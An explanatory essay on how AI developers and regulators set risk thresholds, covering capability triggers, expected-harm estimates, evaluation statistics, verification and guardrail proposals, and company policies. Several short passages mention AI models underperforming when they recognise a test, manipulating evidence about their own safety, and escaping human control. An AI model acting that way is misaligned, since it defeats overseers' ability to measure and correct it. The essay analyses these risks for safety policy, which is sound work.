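A regulator can compare driverless taxis with human drivers because both have driven many millions of miles and both have crashed. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions about biology and work for hours without supervision. The harms their developers fear most, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes human control, have never happened. Most developers have avoided stating a limit on the probability of such a harm. Instead, they specify which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards.

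### Capability thresholds

Developers call such a trigger a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses filters against dangerous requests, checks the users it exempts from the filters, and protects the models against theft. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two levels for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well protected critical systems without human help.

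The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with the limits in aviation and nuclear power, which state how often a given harm is allowed to happen. A capability threshold uses ability as a stand-in for risk. Crossing one shows that a harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well their targets are defended. A model becomes less dangerous when hospitals fix security flaws in their computers, and more dangerous when its developer makes it available to everyone, even though its abilities have not changed.

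Many developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. They warn that risk could then rise gradually without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the permitted risk after ten releases is 2.6 times as high, even though every developer has kept to its rule. The French railway rule avoids this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the old one.

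### What a stated probability would add

SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, has made the fullest case for numerical risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI took the criteria from a framework that some of its staff had helped write, and it scored what the policies promise, which may differ from what the companies do.

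Two arguments for a numerical limit do not depend on the scores. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that names no tolerable risk still chooses one through its safeguards, and outsiders then have trouble questioning that choice. Publishing a limit also lets everyone see when the company relaxes it.

Governments would need numerical thresholds, not verbal ones, to calculate the combined risk from several companies. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. To keep it below 1%, a government would have to limit each developer to about one in 20,000 a year. It would also need a separate measure of usefulness, since a model that refuses every request meets any limit on misuse.

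### Measuring misuse in dollars

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a way to compare the companies' thresholds for misuse by translating them into expected harm:

1. List the kinds of attack, from mass phishing to operations by hostile states.
2. For each kind, multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does.
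3. Repeat the calculation for attackers who have the model's help, and subtract the first result from the second.
4. Add up the differences and multiply by a factor for access. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet, less if only vetted customers can, and possibly more if anyone can download it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises by $40 million to $60 million. Restricting access to the model so that only a tenth of this misuse remains would cut the added harm to $4 million.

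Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in harm worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with a threshold of $1 billion, taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. To get below that threshold, the developer would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

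The team's estimates of how much AI helps attackers are guesses, offered as an illustration. The team tested some of its other assumptions, and the last row below combines two of those tests.

| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Defenders' own AI cancels half the harm from low-skilled attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' own AI cancels all of it | $18.3 billion |
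| The same, with worldwide harm at the low end of its range | $3.7 billion |

Every row is above $1 billion, which supports the team's view that public release of such a model fails the test. But every row uses the same guesses about how much AI helps attackers. Those guesses would have to be 68 times too high to change the verdict in the first row, but only about four times too high in the last.

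Expected harm is also a poor measure of catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean 10,000 frauds of $100,000 each, or a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skilled attacks, most of them small, whereas the California figure refers to damage from a single incident. Farmer's line for reactors dealt with this difference by requiring larger accidents to be more than proportionally rarer, which a single limit on expected dollars does not do.

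### A trigger based on ten trials

The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for hacking is the ability to sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget, so it does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had done this before 2026, but two models released that April have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials, and Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI treated its model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so any measures it took were voluntary.

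To avoid relying on one lucky run, the team would trigger safeguards only when the lower confidence limit on the success rate is above zero. This does not help, because a single success puts that limit above zero however many trials there were. The more serious error is to miss a model that can succeed. Ten trials without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds less than about 26% of the time. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need 299 trials without a success to show, with the same confidence, a rate below 1%.

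### Where the figures run out

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided that they could not yet set a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. A model that helps only with planning has a limited effect. If it raises the chance of success at that stage from 50% to 100%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding doubles, but it may remain tiny because the practical stages require laboratory skill. They caution that AI design tools and automated laboratories are weakening this barrier.

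The method needs estimates for every stage, and nobody has a record to check them against. Companies report thousands of cyberattacks a year, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their observed frequency is effectively zero. Tests of the models do not make up for this, because some are too easy to distinguish between new models and others cover only some of the stages. In Anthropic's own trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on planning tasks as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2, and Opus 4.5's successor seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues do not read a trend into these results, because the samples were small and a model may underperform when it recognises a test.

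One proposal for AI that automates AI research bases its threshold on the speed of AI progress instead of on harm, because nobody has seen such a development before and its effects could take many paths. A model would reach the threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found a more general obstacle. Since a 1975 study of American reactors, engineers have estimated the chance of a major accident by listing what can go wrong, giving each event a probability and combining the results. This works if the list is nearly complete. Assessors cannot list a general-purpose model's failures in advance, because it works in open-ended surroundings and its mistakes may look like correct answers. If the listed failures have a combined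 probability of one in a million and the missed ones have a combined probability of one in 1,000, the calculated figure is about 1,000 times too low.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to design a system so that someone can prove a claim about it, and their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a research programme for doing this. Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose for a city's water. The world model is a set of equations for how chlorine spreads through the pipes and how demand varies. The safety specification requires the chlorine at every tap to stay between two limits. The system proposes a plan, and the verifier uses the equations to check that it meets the specification before anyone carries it out. If the check fails, the plant uses a simple fallback.

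The people who drink the water have to trust the verifier, the equations and the limits, but not the AI system, because an unsafe plan from a badly trained network fails the check like any other unsafe plan. Demand for water varies by chance, so the verifier may not be able to prove that the chlorine always stays within the limits. It can then give a probability instead, for instance that a plan breaks the limits on at most one day in a million. Despite its name, the programme therefore allows a bounded probability of failure.

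Its critics doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying AI threats involve physical systems too complicated to model adequately. Engineers know how chlorine behaves in pipes, but nobody has equations for what a million readers will do with a piece of advice. A small program can check a proof, but only observation can show whether the model fits the world, as Fetzer argued about ordinary programs. Observation provides little evidence about events that have never occurred.

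Doubt about the model a proof relies on limits how much the proof can establish, just as possible shared mistakes limit the reliability that can be claimed for a reactor's two shutdown channels. This is a strong objection to a proof that an AI system will never harm humanity, but a much weaker one to a proof about chlorine.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody knows which model of the world is right. They propose a guardrail that considers many hypotheses, estimates the probability of harm from an action under each, and blocks the action if that probability is too high under any hypothesis that is still plausible. One version relies on a bound on the probability of the true hypothesis. If that probability was *p* before any evidence arrived, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ*p*, however much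 evidence comes in. The guardrail can therefore discard every hypothesis whose probability is below δ*p* and use the highest estimate of harm among the rest.

In an invented example, an AI agent proposes to open a valve in a chemical plant. The limit on the probability of harm is one in 1,000 per action, and each hypothesis started with a probability of at least 10%.

| Hypothesis | Probability now | Chance of harm if it is true |
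|---|---|---|
| The valve is working | 98% | 1 in a million |
| The valve is worn | 1.8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The pipe behind it is blocked | 0.2% | 1 in 5 |

With δ at 1%, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the blocked-pipe hypothesis is kept. The bound on harm is then one in five, and the agent must not act. With δ at 10%, the cut-off is 1% and the hypothesis is dropped. The bound falls to one in 10,000 and the agent may act, but with 90% confidence instead of 99%. Averaging over all three hypotheses gives about one in 2,500, which would also allow the action. The permitted probability of failure is the same at both settings of δ, so the decision depends on the confidence the designers demand. A very cautious guardrail will block the agent whenever a hypothesis that predicts serious harm survives the cut-off, and a guardrail whose list omits the true hypothesis gives no guarantee.

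### Estimates that nobody has validated

The best-known numbers in this debate are estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. That is a forecast rather than a limit, but a government would need some such estimate to enforce a limit.

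The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates rest on no validated method. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), they consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. Insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Some forecasters use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence about whether people can control a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because the physics is well understood, and AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating it as a number makes it look more solid than it is.

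They also argue that restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download burdens people who would have used them. To do so legitimately, a government owes those people reasons they could accept, and a guess is not enough. They do not object to forecasting in general, and they think forecasts may be useful to companies.

Their criticism of the extinction figures seems right to me to the extent that nobody can check them.

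Under a stated limit, the effect of unreliable risk estimates depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is too dangerous before restricting it, unreliable estimates favour release. If the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, as an aircraft manufacturer must, they count against release. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about liberty supports placing the burden on the government. The argument about consent supports placing it on the developer, because people outside the company would bear the catastrophe. The criticism of these estimates is weaker for cybercrime, where investigators can compare forecasts with reported losses.

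In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now rejects the picture of a "fixed, random probability of disaster" and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is true, but it is not an argument against a limit. The shuttle's collision probability also depends on its designers' choices, which is why a limit can influence them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as adding that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". He gives no figure there. The blogger considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and without a figure the two cannot easily establish how far apart they are.

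### Prohibition, and who may choose the number

Some people think certain risks should not be permitted at any probability. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of managing the danger. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

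A ban works well when inspectors can see whether someone has broken it, as they can with a landmine factory. A ban on models with a dangerous ability depends on tests, which can miss the ability, as the ten hacking trials show. Even though the rule allows no failures, the evidence for compliance still has some probability of being wrong. A ban on an action, such as giving a model control of nuclear weapons, avoids much of this difficulty.

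Others accept a numerical limit but object to letting a company choose it, because the company gains from a lenient answer. Ford's calculation about fuel leaks was suspect for the same reason. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and they cite proposals to let panels of the public and other interested groups contribute to the decision. Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

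### What the published rules require

None of the main thresholds and criteria in current use sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | What it specifies | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Abilities that call for a "strong argument" that the risk is controlled | None in its thresholds |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Abilities that count as "High" or "Critical" | None in its thresholds |
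| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Help to attackers that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| California's law, SB 53 | Harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| EU code of practice | Acceptance criteria with a safety margin | Left to the developer |

Anthropic's policy uses numbers to measure ability, but for harm it uses phrases such as "significantly more likely". One of its thresholds covers AI that does the work of AI researchers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal pace, probably because of automation. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, twice that pace would make it 81 times as effective.

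Anthropic's commitments have also become weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Its reason is that a careful developer that paused alone could leave development to careless ones. If so, an industry-wide limit is more necessary. OpenAI has kept its existing approach. In May it published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe, and said that its older framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

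Developers can sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues report that the code requires them to apply acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin, for example in case a model improves after testing or users get around its safeguards. Developers may express a risk as a range of probabilities and damage in euros, or as "moderate" or "critical". Margins are easier to set with numbers. A developer with a limit of one in 10,000 who suspects that its estimate could be ten times too low can aim for an estimate of one in 100,000, but it is hard to say how large a margin below "critical" should be. The code also asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it does not define.

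California's law may even discourage developers from publishing a probability. Stelling and colleagues note that it fines a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A court can hold a company to a published probability more easily than to a promise of a strong argument, because the company can dispute what "strong" means. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to publish a figure.

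Events since October have changed the pace of development more than the form of the rules. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model until January. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, close to the company's own threshold of doubling. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework.

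In its policy, Anthropic asks developers at that threshold to allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since the systems may by then be doing much of the analysis. Possible manipulation is a harder problem for a stated limit than a shortage of data, because the zero-failure rule is valid only if a system behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that can recognise a test, and has a reason to pass it, could complete 13,809 trials without a failure and still be likely to fail in use.
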